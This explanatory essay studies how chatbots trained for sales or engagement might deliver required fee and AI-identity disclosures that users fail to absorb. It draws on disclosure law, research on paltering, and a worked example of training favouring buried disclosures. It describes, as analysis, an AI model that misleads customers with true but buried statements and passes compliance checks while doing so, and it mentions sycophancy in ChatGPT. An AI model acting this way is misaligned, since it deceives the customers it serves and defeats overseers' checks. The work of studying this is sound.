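# Malicious Compliance with Required Disclosures by AI Systems Trained for Engagement or Sales

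## What does it mean to disclose a risk without informing the user?

A required disclosure is information that a law, a regulator or an operator's own rule obliges a system to give its user, such as that a loan carries a fee, that an investment can lose money, that a company paid for a recommendation, or that the assistant is a machine. Companies now use chatbots built on language models to sell products and to keep people chatting. A disclosure on a printed form is fixed, but a chatbot writes new sentences for each user, so anything that influences its replies in general can also influence its disclosures.

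Malicious compliance means following the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. People mostly use the phrase for employees who follow a bad instruction to the letter. An AI model rewarded in training for sales, time spent or approval might learn to disclose every fee and risk it must, but in ways that leave users uninformed. Researchers have so far tested only parts of this hypothesis.

### An invented loan chat

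In a hypothetical case, a customer asks a lender's assistant about borrowing $10,000 over five years. She mentions that she expects to pay it all back in a little over a year, when she sells her flat. The loan has an early-repayment fee of 3% of the balance for anyone who pays it off in the first three years. She would owe about $8,000 by then, so the fee would be about $240. The lender requires the assistant to mention the fee before it offers the application link.

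The assistant could say, "Before you decide, you should know that if you pay this loan off in the first three years, there is a fee of 3% of what you still owe. On your plan, that would be about $240." It would then give the rate and the monthly payment, followed by the link.

Another disclosure reads, "Your rate is fixed, so your monthly payment never changes and you can plan around it. As with many fixed-rate loans, an early-repayment fee may apply in some circumstances, but most of our customers never pay one, and you can clear the balance whenever it suits you. Applying takes about five minutes. Here is the link."

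Both replies state that there is a fee. If most customers do keep their loans to the end, every sentence in the second reply is true. The replies differ in delivery, which includes a disclosure's wording, position, length and timing, and what surrounds it. The plain reply puts the fee first and calculates it for this customer. The soft reply mentions the fee in the middle of a paragraph, gives no figure, and follows it with a reassurance that applies to most customers but not to her.

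### Made, noticed, understood, used

Disclosing the fee helps the customer only if the assistant states it and she notices it, understands it, and uses it in her decision. These four stages follow *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016), a staff summary of a workshop at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC requires necessary disclosures to be "clear and conspicuous".

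A company can disclose a risk without informing people of it, because they may not read the disclosure. Mariea Grubbs Hoy told the workshop about people who looked at an advertisement for a prescription allergy medicine. Eighty percent said they had read at least half of the risk notice, but eye tracking showed that most had not read it. Interviews afterwards showed that they had assumed the notice contained things they already knew, or didn't need to know because the risk was low.

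A user can also notice a disclosure and learn little from it. Joel Reidenberg and his co-authors studied vague terms in privacy policies, including "may" and "some", which both appear in the soft loan reply. Susan Kleimann, who designed mortgage disclosures over 18 rounds of interviews, described comprehension as "much more than being able to identify a word or find something". It includes applying the information to oneself. By that standard, a user understands a disclosure if she noticed it and can say correctly what it means for her own decision. A customer who remembers only that "there was something about a fee" would need to be able to say something like "I'll owe about $240 if I sell next year".

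In conversation, people may also mistake steering for good manners. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily flagged blatant manipulation, but they often missed it when it took the form of politeness, flattery or verbosity, or accepted it as ordinary chatbot behavior. The soft reply's reassurance is friendly in the same way.

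The hardest stage for an outsider to judge is whether the customer used the disclosure in making the decision. A customer may understand the $240 fee and still take the loan because a good rate can be worth it. So the outcome of the sale does not prove whether the disclosure worked.

A compliance check covers only the first stage. It is any test, by a person or a program, of whether the required content appeared in the required form. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) provides a good example of an automated check. Han took five disclosure rules, based mainly on a model rulebook of the Korean securities industry, and used detectors to look for the required language in a language model's replies, such as the warning that an investor may lose the principal. Han calls the results rates of detected language, not rates of legal compliance.

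Human auditors can also check what a chatbot says without checking what customers understand. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of a sales chatbot, Javo, on 100 live websites. Auditors labelled its replies for unsupported claims, unauthorised offers, pressure tactics, and failure to disclose that it was an AI when a customer asked, but nobody tested what customers had understood. Returns, cancellations and complaints did not rise during the trial, which is some evidence against gross misunderstanding. It would be weak evidence for a loan like the invented example, where the customer first encounters the fee more than a year after signing.

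In the loan chat, a program that searches for the word "fee" anywhere before the application link would pass both replies.

### Neighbouring failures, and the question of intent

The soft reply is closer to what psychologists call paltering, misleading someone with true statements, than to omission or lying. The check would have caught the omission of the fee, and anyone with the loan terms could have caught the lie "there is no early-repayment fee". *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate and truthfully tells her that more than 100 people sent in résumés. The statement leads her to believe, falsely, that she has rivals, so the recruiter has done more than keep quiet.

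Rogers and colleagues surveyed 65 executives on a negotiation course about paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, and 80% said they thought of themselves as being honest when they did it. In a later experiment, the people on the receiving end judged paltering as harshly as a false statement. A check that confirms each sentence separately applies the speaker's standard rather than the listener's. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models with the example of an assistant that mentions an investment fund's historically strong returns but leaves out its high risks. A check for a risk warning would catch that omission, but it would not catch malicious compliance, in which the assistant includes the warning and still misleads the user.

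Rogers and colleagues build the speaker's intention into their definition. A definition for AI systems is better without it, despite the word "malicious". A bank that tries ten scripts, keeps whichever closes the most loans, and repeats this every month may well end up with a script that makes the fee easy to miss, even if every scriptwriter meant well. Training can select among an AI system's replies in the same way.

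Other researchers have reached similar positions. Shi and colleagues define manipulative chatbot behaviour by its observable effect on users, whether a designer planned the behaviour or it emerged in training. *AI Deception* (2023) treats deception as systematically causing false beliefs to reach some outcome other than the truth, and applies this even to models that merely imitate common human mistakes. Liang and colleagues go further and describe a system's "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it in fact prioritises. The argument in this section does not depend on that stronger claim.

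If we set intent aside, we probably cannot distinguish malicious compliance from ordinary bad writing on the basis of a single reply. A clumsy writer could have produced the soft reply by accident. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label paltering, vague wording and similar faults in model output, their agreement was barely better than chance, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

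The better evidence is a pattern over many replies. A clumsy model should bury a loan's advantages about as often as its fees, while a maliciously compliant one buries the facts that discourage the sale. Detecting this pattern requires comparing the model's replies with those it gives when conveying the same facts with no commercial goal. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) made this comparison in 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. When the prompt gave a model an institution's goal, the model hardly ever dropped more of the unfavourable facts. It tended to move the favourable ones forward and slant the wording, as when a maximum of $8,900 became "just $8,900". The study did no training, so it shows that models can slant how they present true facts when prompted with a goal, but leaves open whether sales training would make them do so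 without such a prompt.

### How feedback trains a model

A language model starts out as a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good replies, then train it on feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the feedback step, called reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, and a scoring system rates each one. The developers then adjust the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeat the process. The rating is called the reward, and training pushes the model to increase it.

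Often the reward comes from preference pairs, two replies to the same message with a label for the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r such that the preferred reply comes out ahead. The usual formula sets the probability that reply A beats reply B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted probability that the first does better is 50%. If the first leads by one point, it is about 73%, and by three points, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the pairs. Either way, the label records which reply did better but not why, so the model shifts towards whatever the replies that did better have in common.

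The definition of "better" is therefore crucial. Outcome training means training a model to raise a measured result such as purchases, clicks, time spent, return visits or user approval. Published examples now exist for each of the three main kinds of signal.

Approval signals come from users' ratings of a model's responses. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and one of the changes was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear even when it was inaccurate or against their interests, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

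Engagement signals record whether people keep talking or come back. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta refined the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Other models predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and Meta used those predictions to choose training examples. The best new version raised engagement depth by 19.4% in a week-long test. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a more cautious design for the mental-health chatbot Ash, which considers the predicted chance that a user returns alongside signals about the user's welfare.

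Sales are the most direct training signal. To train Javo, Tannenbaum, who founded the company that sells it, built 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in real commercial conversations. In each pair, the preferred message came before a stated intent to buy, a booking or a sales lead, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. A separate set of 34,000 examples trained the model to offer only discounts allowed by the site's policy, make only claims found in the catalogue, and disclose that it is an AI when asked. Among visitors who used the chat, the resulting model converted 21.6% more than a leading general-purpose model in the same set-up.

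Training a model this way could teach it to disclose a risk without informing the customer. One set of examples trains it to follow the rules, another trains it to sell, and neither records whether the customer understood. If a plainly stated fee makes even a few borrowers hesitate, pairs of this kind will tend to favour softer wording. Tannenbaum does not report that Javo softens its wording, and on the financial sites in the trial it only explained services and booked consultations.

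### Three claims to test separately

The suspicion about outcome training breaks down into a chain:

1. Outcome training changes how a model delivers required disclosures.
2. The changed delivery lowers users' understanding.
3. Compliance checks miss the change.

Malicious compliance is a real product of training only if training changes how a model makes required disclosures, the change misleads users, and a competent auditor could miss it. Each condition can fail alone. A model trained for sales might disclose fees exactly as it did before. It might disclose them differently without doing harm, since a shorter warning can be clearer. Or it might mislead people in a way that any competent auditor would notice. No known study has tested all three conditions on one system.

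Testing whether training changes how a model delivers a warning requires comparing the model before and after training, using the same facts and prompts. Han made such a comparison with a different kind of training, which taught a model a terse, unformatted Korean style and never mentioned disclosure. Detected investment warnings still fell by about 22 percentage points, mostly because the replies had become so short. The figure should be treated with some caution because Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced each batch of replies. It also measures the omission of warnings, while the loan chat raises the possibility that the warning stays but its delivery changes.

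Measuring the effect on understanding doesn't require a trained model. An experimenter can write the plain and soft replies by hand, show each to a random half of a group of borrowers, and ask them what early repayment would cost.

A search for the word "fee" would miss the change, but a rule that requires the percentage would catch it. Even a carefully built check can become less reliable when the model changes. Han ran two detectors over the same replies, and agreement between them ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 depending on which version of the model had written the text. A company could validate its check on one model, retrain the model to sell, and end up with a less reliable check without having changed it.

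## What do disclosure rules demand, and how have firms met them without informing people?

Depending on the rule, a compliance check may test whether information appears somewhere, whether it is prominent, whether it arrives at a particular moment, or whether people can understand it. The new chatbot laws mostly regulate whether, how prominently and when information appears, and their main notice tells users that they are talking to a machine. Fees, risks and sponsorships mostly fall under older consumer law, where compliance depends more on what people end up believing.

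### What the chatbot laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, its operator must give a "clear and conspicuous notification" that it is not human. The statute doesn't define that phrase or specify when to give the notice. In *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law firm Skadden noted that the statute also doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggested that cautious companies give the notice anyway.

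Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. A separate clause requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It does not require the disclosure to be prominent, so a line of small type that few parents see might satisfy its wording. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that California's governor had since signed bills that go beyond notices to protect children, including limits on chatbot sessions.

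Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), operators must tell users of every age that they are not communicating with a human. They must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but users cannot sue, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out that the law does not specify when one interaction ends and the next begins. On a literal reading, a company could treat every short pause as the end of an interaction and restart the three-hour clock each time, so a heavy user might see only one notice in a whole day of chatting.

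Twelve states have passed companion-chatbot laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that those of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, while those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require a clear and conspicuous disclosure that the user is talking to an AI. Some require it only at the outset, others require repeated notices, and several set a shorter interval for minors, which in some states is one hour.

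None of this would help the borrower in the loan chat much. California's law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service or its own operations, and Tobey and colleagues found exceptions for business uses in every state law except Hawaii's. A chatbot that a company uses to build brand loyalty may still count as a "companion," as IAPP's *A view from DC* warned about the Washington law.

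An earlier draft of the California bill came closer to regulating what companies train for. It would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted text has no such duty. Legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). An operator in California can therefore train a companion chatbot to maximise the time users spend with it, as long as it shows the required notices. Most of the other state laws require reasonable measures against manipulative or engagement-maximising techniques, but only for minors.

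Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me* (2026) explains that a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left this duty unchanged. The only extension within Article 50, for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 and has now expired.

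The EU rule does more than its American counterparts to make sure people understand the disclosure. Companies must give the information in a "clear and distinguishable manner" by the first interaction. In guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission (2026) interprets "clear" as noticeable, accessible and easy to understand. A notice fails if people can easily miss it in normal use. Putting the disclosure in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, nor is a label such as "assistant" or a statement that "this system uses LLMs". The Commission recognises that too many notices lead people to ignore them ("banner blindness"), and accepts one prominent notice in most cases, but it expects reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice and AI companions. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

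Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require a company to tell users that it trained its assistant to sell. Under the European Commission's reading, an AI agent must disclose on whose behalf it acts. But a customer who knows that a bank's chatbot is a machine may still assume it gives neutral advice.

How much training can alter these disclosures depends on who or what writes them. Training the model cannot change the wording of a fixed banner that an operator puts above the chat window, though it can change the conversation below. Other disclosures must come from the model itself. The Commission expects a chatbot to say what it is whenever a user asks, and Utah has a similar rule. A model rewarded for keeping people chatting could answer in one plain sentence, or it could mention that it is software halfway through a warm paragraph.

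Sponsorship rules are older than the chatbot rules and also apply to human advertisers. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertisements that imitate news articles, collects the main tests. The table lists these tests beside the chatbot rules.

| Rule | Operative words | What they govern |
|---|---|---|
| California, where users might be misled | "clear and conspicuous notification" | Presence and prominence |
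| California, known minors | "at least every three hours" | Presence, prominence and timing |
| California, warning about suitability for minors | "shall disclose to a user" | Presence |
| New York, all users | "at the beginning of any AI companion interaction" | Presence, prominence and timing |
| The ten other state companion laws | Clear and conspicuous disclosure, in varying words | Presence and prominence; timing varies |
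| EU AI Act, Article 50 | "clear and distinguishable manner" | Prominence and timing; the guidelines add ease of understanding |
| US sponsorship guidance (FTC) | "as close as possible to where users will look first" | Prominence |
| EU directive on unfair commercial practices | "making that clear in the content" | Prominence and ease of understanding |
| UK advertising regulator (ASA) | "upfront, in a prominent and easily noticeable place" | Prominence and timing |

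No rule in the table requires a company to show that its users understood the disclosure. American law comes closest to such a requirement in how regulators and courts interpret broad standards.

### "Clear and conspicuous" and "net impression"

The FTC has long used the phrase "clear and conspicuous". Its 2013 staff guidance on online advertising, *.com Disclosures*, considers how close a disclosure is to the claim it qualifies, how prominent it is, whether anything distracts from it and whether people can understand the language. The ultimate test is "whether the information intended to be disclosed is actually conveyed to consumers". By that test, the right font size alone is not enough for a company to comply.

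The FTC's endorsement guides, revised in 2023, add that nothing else in a message should contradict or mitigate the disclosure. The soft loan reply would probably fail that test because of its reassurance. But the guides concern paid endorsements, and a judge need not interpret the new chatbot laws the same way.

The FTC and the courts decide whether a communication is deceptive by its net impression, the overall message that a reasonable person takes from it. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) sets out the three elements of deception in US law: the act misleads a consumer or is likely to, the consumer's interpretation is reasonable in the circumstances, and the matter is material, which roughly means that it could affect the consumer's choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

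In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a federal appeals court applied the net-impression test to a buried disclosure. The defendants had posted cheques for about $3.50 to small businesses and individuals. Small print on the back stated that cashing the cheque signed the recipient up for internet access at a monthly fee. About 225,000 recipients cashed the cheques, and fewer than 1% of them ever logged on. The court found the mailing deceptive even though the disclosure was accurate. The log-on figure was useful evidence of what recipients had understood, which nobody could have learned from the cheque itself.

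The borrower who received the soft reply might have a similar case, since a reasonable person with her plan could conclude that early repayment would cost nothing extra. Companies that sell financial products also face a federal ban on "abusive" conduct, which includes materially interfering with a consumer's ability to understand a product's terms. Gillis and colleagues note that state consumer laws typically lack this ban. Their subject is discrimination in lending, but they also found that regulators have left many questions open about how the federal standards apply to algorithms.

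So US law can reach a disclosure that is present but buried. Enforcing it against a chatbot is harder in practice, because someone has to read the whole conversation and judge its effect. A regulator could show a judge the Cyberspace.com cheque, which was much the same for every recipient, but a chatbot might write a different explanation of the fee for each of 225,000 customers.

### Complete disclosures that people missed

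Companies were making true disclosures hard to absorb long before chatbots. Ruth Day, a psychologist at Duke University, studied a television advertisement for the allergy spray Nasonex that featured an animated bee. The bee was fairly still while the voice-over described the benefits, but moved about and flapped its wings during the side effects. Viewers took in less about the side effects, which Day attributed to the distraction. The soundtrack contained the required warnings, so anyone who checked a transcript would have passed the advertisement. Her results don't establish that the company planned the effect.

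Website owners have done something similar with consent. European privacy law requires them to ask before tracking visitors, and most do so with a pop-up banner. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 of the UK's most visited websites that used one of five popular banner tools. Only 11.8% met the paper's minimal legal conditions, which included making it as easy to refuse as to accept. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Visitors could still refuse with another click, so the banner would have passed a check that it existed and offered a way to refuse.

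Papadogiannakis and colleagues measured the same kind of design on a larger scale. They gathered 186,000 advertising links from 450 news websites and used an automated method to find "problematic advertorials", promotional pages that look like journalism and sit on domains with signs of fraud or other risks. About one in three of the news sites carried advertisements for such pages. Of the pages the researchers visited as a US user, 41% included the disclosure "This is an advertisement and not an actual news article", or something close to it.

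The typical disclaimer sat 96% of the way down the page. In 69% of cases, the disclaimer or label was in type smaller than the page's median size, and 42% of disclaimers had less contrast with the background than web accessibility guidelines recommend. Disclaimers required an eighth- or ninth-grade reading level, compared with fifth or sixth grade for the surrounding sales text. To the advertisers' credit, a short label such as "Advertorial" often appeared at the very top, but it leaves out details such as who profits from the sale.

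The researchers selected pages that already looked suspicious, and hidden disclaimers were among the features they looked for, so these figures don't show how often ordinary advertisers bury disclosures. The researchers also measured layout and language rather than what readers understood. On reader understanding, they cite an earlier study of 800 adults, in which only 9% recognised an advertisement of this type as advertising.

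Readers of a finished disclosure can't easily tell whether someone made it confusing on purpose. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin avoided this problem by using a laboratory game in *Complex Disclosure* (2022). A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully to a receiver, but could choose how complicated to make the report, from the number itself to a string of up to 20 numbers that added up to it. The receiver then had a minute to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high ones.

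A sender whose secret number is 3 could truthfully report either "3" or a string of numbers that adds up to 3, such as "7, −4, 9, −6, 2, −5". If a receiver assumes that anyone with good news would report it simply, they should treat every complicated string as bad news and guess low, so the sender would gain nothing from complexity.

Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and used them more when the number was low. This worked because receivers systematically guessed too high. The analysis suggests that receivers either didn't see why a sender would choose a complex report or overestimated their own ability to do the addition. The experiment is good evidence that a truthfulness rule alone doesn't stop people from hiding bad news when they profit from it. However, it was a game with small stakes, and the senders were people who understood their incentive, whereas a company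 can produce a confusing disclosure without any of its staff intending to.

### Willis on deception that nobody intended

The law professor Lauren Willis describes how that happens in *Deception by Design* (2020). Online businesses routinely show different versions of a page to different visitors and keep the one that sells more. Software can now generate the versions, test them continuously and choose a different winner for each type of customer. The software records each sale but not whether the page presented the product well or confused the buyer, so it can select a design that everyone at the company would have rejected.

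A hypothetical lender tests two web pages on 50,000 visitors each. The page that states the early-repayment fee plainly brings in 2,000 applications, and the page with softer wording brings in 2,200. If the pages were equally effective, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 tests, so the software keeps the softer page. The 200 extra applicants could be people whom the plain wording would have scared off needlessly, or people who plan to repay early and don't know about the fee. The lender can't distinguish the two groups from its sales figures, and it has no commercial reason to try.

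Willis argues that this also weakens enforcement. Lawyers used to build a deception case from a copy of the advertisement, perhaps with a survey of how people understood it and an internal memo showing the company's intent. If software chooses the design, no such memo may exist. If each customer briefly sees a different page, investigators may struggle to find the version that misled people.

Her argument rests mainly on how the process works, and companies rarely publish the tests that would show how often it leads to deception. Software is less likely to choose pages that customers come to resent if the business also scores it on refunds, complaints and repeat purchases, and a manager can veto a design that tests well. But complaints and refunds are little help with costs that customers discover late, such as an early-repayment fee, and a manager who has to approve hundreds of small wording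 changes may miss a misleading one.

### Ben-Shahar and Schneider on disclosure that fails anyway

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that required disclosures usually fail even if everyone acts in good faith. A disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right facts and every later stage succeeds, from the company's wording to the customer's decision.

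Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against mandated disclosure is about quantity. A single mortgage or insurance policy has more important features than most people can weigh, so a full disclosure overloads them and a short one leaves out things that matter. Even a well-written notice competes for attention with all the others a person sees in a day. Many people also read poorly, struggle with percentages, or would rather not make the decision at all. Lawmakers tend to respond to each failure by requiring more disclosure, because it costs the government little and few people oppose it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler wording can make disclosure work, since the choices themselves are complicated.

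Few online shoppers read software licence agreements, even without clever design to keep them from the terms. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Good-faith disclosures can also do damage. James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo, economists at the FTC, tested a proposed notice that told borrowers how much their mortgage broker would earn. In their experiment with more than 500 recent mortgage customers, published in 2004, the notice led more people to choose the more expensive loan because it drew their attention to the broker's fee and away from the total cost.

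Lacko and Pappalardo's later work is harder to reconcile with Ben-Shahar and Schneider's pessimism. For a 2007 report, they showed mortgage forms to 819 recent customers and asked about the loans. With the official forms of the time, about half could not identify the loan amount, and two-thirds did not realise that they would pay a penalty if they refinanced within two years. The federal form had a tick-box stating that a borrower who paid off the loan early "may" have to pay a penalty. Government officials had written that wording, so a lender could fill in the form exactly as instructed and still leave customers uninformed. With a clearer form that the economists designed, the share of correct answers rose from 61% to 80%.

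That improvement shows that delivery affects understanding, and that good writers can produce a much clearer form than a bad official one. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could reply that people in a test have the form in front of them when they answer, while real borrowers sign a stack of paper in a hurry, and that a fifth of the answers were still wrong.

Their argument may be weaker for chatbots in one respect. A form has to cover every borrower, but a chatbot can tell one borrower the single fact that affects her when she needs it. The plain reply in the loan chat explains the fee in two sentences. If much of the trouble with forms is their length, a chatbot trained to inform people could succeed where forms have failed.

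### What the two explanations predict

A customer who signs a loan without understanding the fee fits both explanations, so that outcome alone can't show which is right. The explanations differ on what would happen if the seller's incentive changed. If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, customers should do about as badly with a chatbot that has no commercial goal as with one that a lender trained on sales. They should also miss the loan's attractive terms about as often as equally complicated fees.

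If Willis is right, buyers should understand less with the sales-trained chatbot than with the other one, especially about facts that put them off. The gap should grow as the lender runs more rounds of testing or training. Facts that don't affect sales, such as the name of the lender's regulator, should remain as clear as before.

Each account has some support in the evidence from people and firms. *Complex Disclosure* supports strategic hiding, because senders could make any number hard to read and did so more often when the number was low. The software licences support Ben-Shahar and Schneider. The advertorials are ambiguous. Lawyers write stiff prose whatever the incentive, which could explain the disclaimers' higher reading level, but it less easily explains why so many were in small, faint type at the bottom of the page. None of this evidence involves a trained language model, and in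 most of it a person could have chosen the design deliberately.

The explanations also limit each other. The pressure that Willis describes exists only where a clear disclosure changes some people's decisions. If customers ignored even a plainly stated fee, the lender would lose no sales by stating it plainly, and neither testing nor training would favor burying it. Lenders had little to gain from softening the wording of old mortgage forms that two-thirds of borrowers misread. A lender that replaced those forms with two clear sentences in a chat would probably lose a few borrowers who repay early, and would then gain from softening the wording.

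## Why might training on engagement or sales produce disclosures that users miss?

Willis's argument about web pages also applies to training a chatbot. Each message an assistant might send either passes or fails a compliance check, and each has a reward, which for a sales assistant is the share of customers who buy after reading it. Training makes messages that fail the check rare, and among those that pass, it favours the ones with higher reward. If understanding the bad news in a disclosure makes customers less likely to buy, training will tend to favour messages that fewer customers understand.

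A language model's wording varies from one reply to the next, so training can reinforce the wordings that earn more reward. Unlike the senders in *Complex Disclosure*, the model doesn't need to predict what it would gain from them.

### Reward and restraint

Developers seldom train a model on reward alone, because its text tends to degenerate. The usual method subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

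average reward − β × drift

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the new model gives every message the same probability as the old one did, and it grows as the two models diverge. The number β sets the price of drift. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the model that scores best on this combined measure:

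new probability of m = old probability of m × exp(r(m)/β) ÷ Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small β lets it move further away. As β approaches zero, output concentrates on the highest-reward messages among those the starting model could already produce, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, the best-scoring model produces only its highest-reward text. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that some recent recipes for training models to reason leave the penalty out.

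Z cancels when we compare two messages, so the odds of one against the other change by a factor of exp(difference in reward ÷ β). This is the ideal end point, and real training only approximates it.

The sales reward, rather than the compliance check, tilts a model towards disclosures that users miss. Dymetman studies training in which the reward depends only on whether an output passes or fails. Ideally, this training removes the starting model's failing outputs and keeps the passing ones in their old proportions. A model that wrote four plain disclosures for every buried one would still do so after ideal compliance training. In practice, Dymetman argues, a model usually can't match the ideal exactly, and strong training can then push it towards a handful of passing outputs. So a model trained only to comply might also settle on a single phrasing, which could by bad luck be a poor one.

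### Plain and buried delivery in numbers

In an invented example, a lender's assistant either states the early-repayment fee plainly or buries it, and both versions always pass the check. It states the fee plainly in 80% of its replies. Of the customers who get the plain version, 10% take the loan and 70% understand the fee. It buries the fee in the other 20% of replies, and of the customers who get that version, 14% take the loan and 20% understand the fee.

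Both purchase rates fit the assumption that customers take the loan 7.6% of the time if they understand the fee and 15.6% of the time if they don't.

The lender now trains the assistant on purchases with β = 0.02. The difference in reward is 0.04, so the odds of buried against plain delivery grow by a factor of exp(0.04/0.02), or about 7.4. They were 1 to 4 and become 7.4 to 4, which makes buried delivery about 65% of replies. Other values of β give other results:

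| | Buried replies | Customers who buy | Customers who understand | Replies that pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10.8% | 60% | 100% |
| β = 0.1 | 27% | 11.1% | 56% | 100% |
| β = 0.02 | 65% | 12.6% | 38% | 100% |
| β = 0.01 | 93% | 13.7% | 23% | 100% |

With β = 0.02, the shift stops at 65% because the penalty for drift becomes too large. Burying the fee every time would raise the purchase rate by 3.2 percentage points, but the penalty would offset that gain almost exactly.

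The lender sees perfect compliance and a one-sixth rise in sales, but the whole increase comes from customers who don't understand the fee. Out of every 1,000 customers, the number who take the loan without understanding the fee rises from about 62 to 97, while the number who take it and understand the fee falls from about 46 to 29.

A real model can produce thousands of versions between the two extremes. On the same assumption, each 10-point drop in understanding adds 0.8 points to the purchase rate, which multiplies a version's odds by about 1.5 when β = 0.02. Training can therefore favour many small changes that would each look harmless to a reviewer. It also favours clearer statements of the loan's attractions, since customers who understand them are more likely to buy.

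Training for engagement works the same way, except that it rewards minutes of use or return visits instead of purchases. Here, reminding users to take a break or that their companion is a machine might end the session, so a model that must give the reminder could immediately follow it with a question about the user's day.

### What a model can vary

The soft loan reply combined several of the choices below. An AI system can still make some of them even if a rule dictates the exact sentence about the fee.

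| Choice | How it could make the fee easier to miss | If a rule fixes the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The fee sits in the middle of a paragraph | Still open |
| Order | The low rate and the monthly payment come first | Still open |
| Length | A 300-word reply surrounds one sentence about the fee | Open for the surrounding text |
| Abstraction | "3% of the outstanding balance" replaces "$240 on your plan" | The model can't reword the sentence, but it can leave out the $240 |
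| Bundling | The fee shares a list with the complaints address and the cookie policy | Still open |
| Timing | The fee appears after the customer has filled in the form | Open unless the rule names a moment |
| Reassurance | "Most customers never pay it" comes next | Still open |

An operator can remove more of these choices by displaying the disclosure itself instead of leaving it to the model. In Tannenbaum's trial of Javo, for example, every chat with either AI model carried the same line, "I'm an AI shopping assistant". Similarly, the operator of a loan chat could show the fee in a box beside the conversation. The model could still reassure the customer or distract them with a question about moving dates.

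*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* provides evidence that the way a chatbot speaks around a disclosure affects commercial results. In the study, a truck-sharing platform's voice chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers. When the bot said at the start that it was a machine, drivers were about 11% less likely to respond. Adding interjections and filler words to its speech raised responses by over 5.6% and conversation length by 24.9%, and results improved even when the bot disclosed what it was. The developers chose those speech habits by hand, but training a model to prolong conversations could also produce them.

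### Evidence that clear disclosure costs sales

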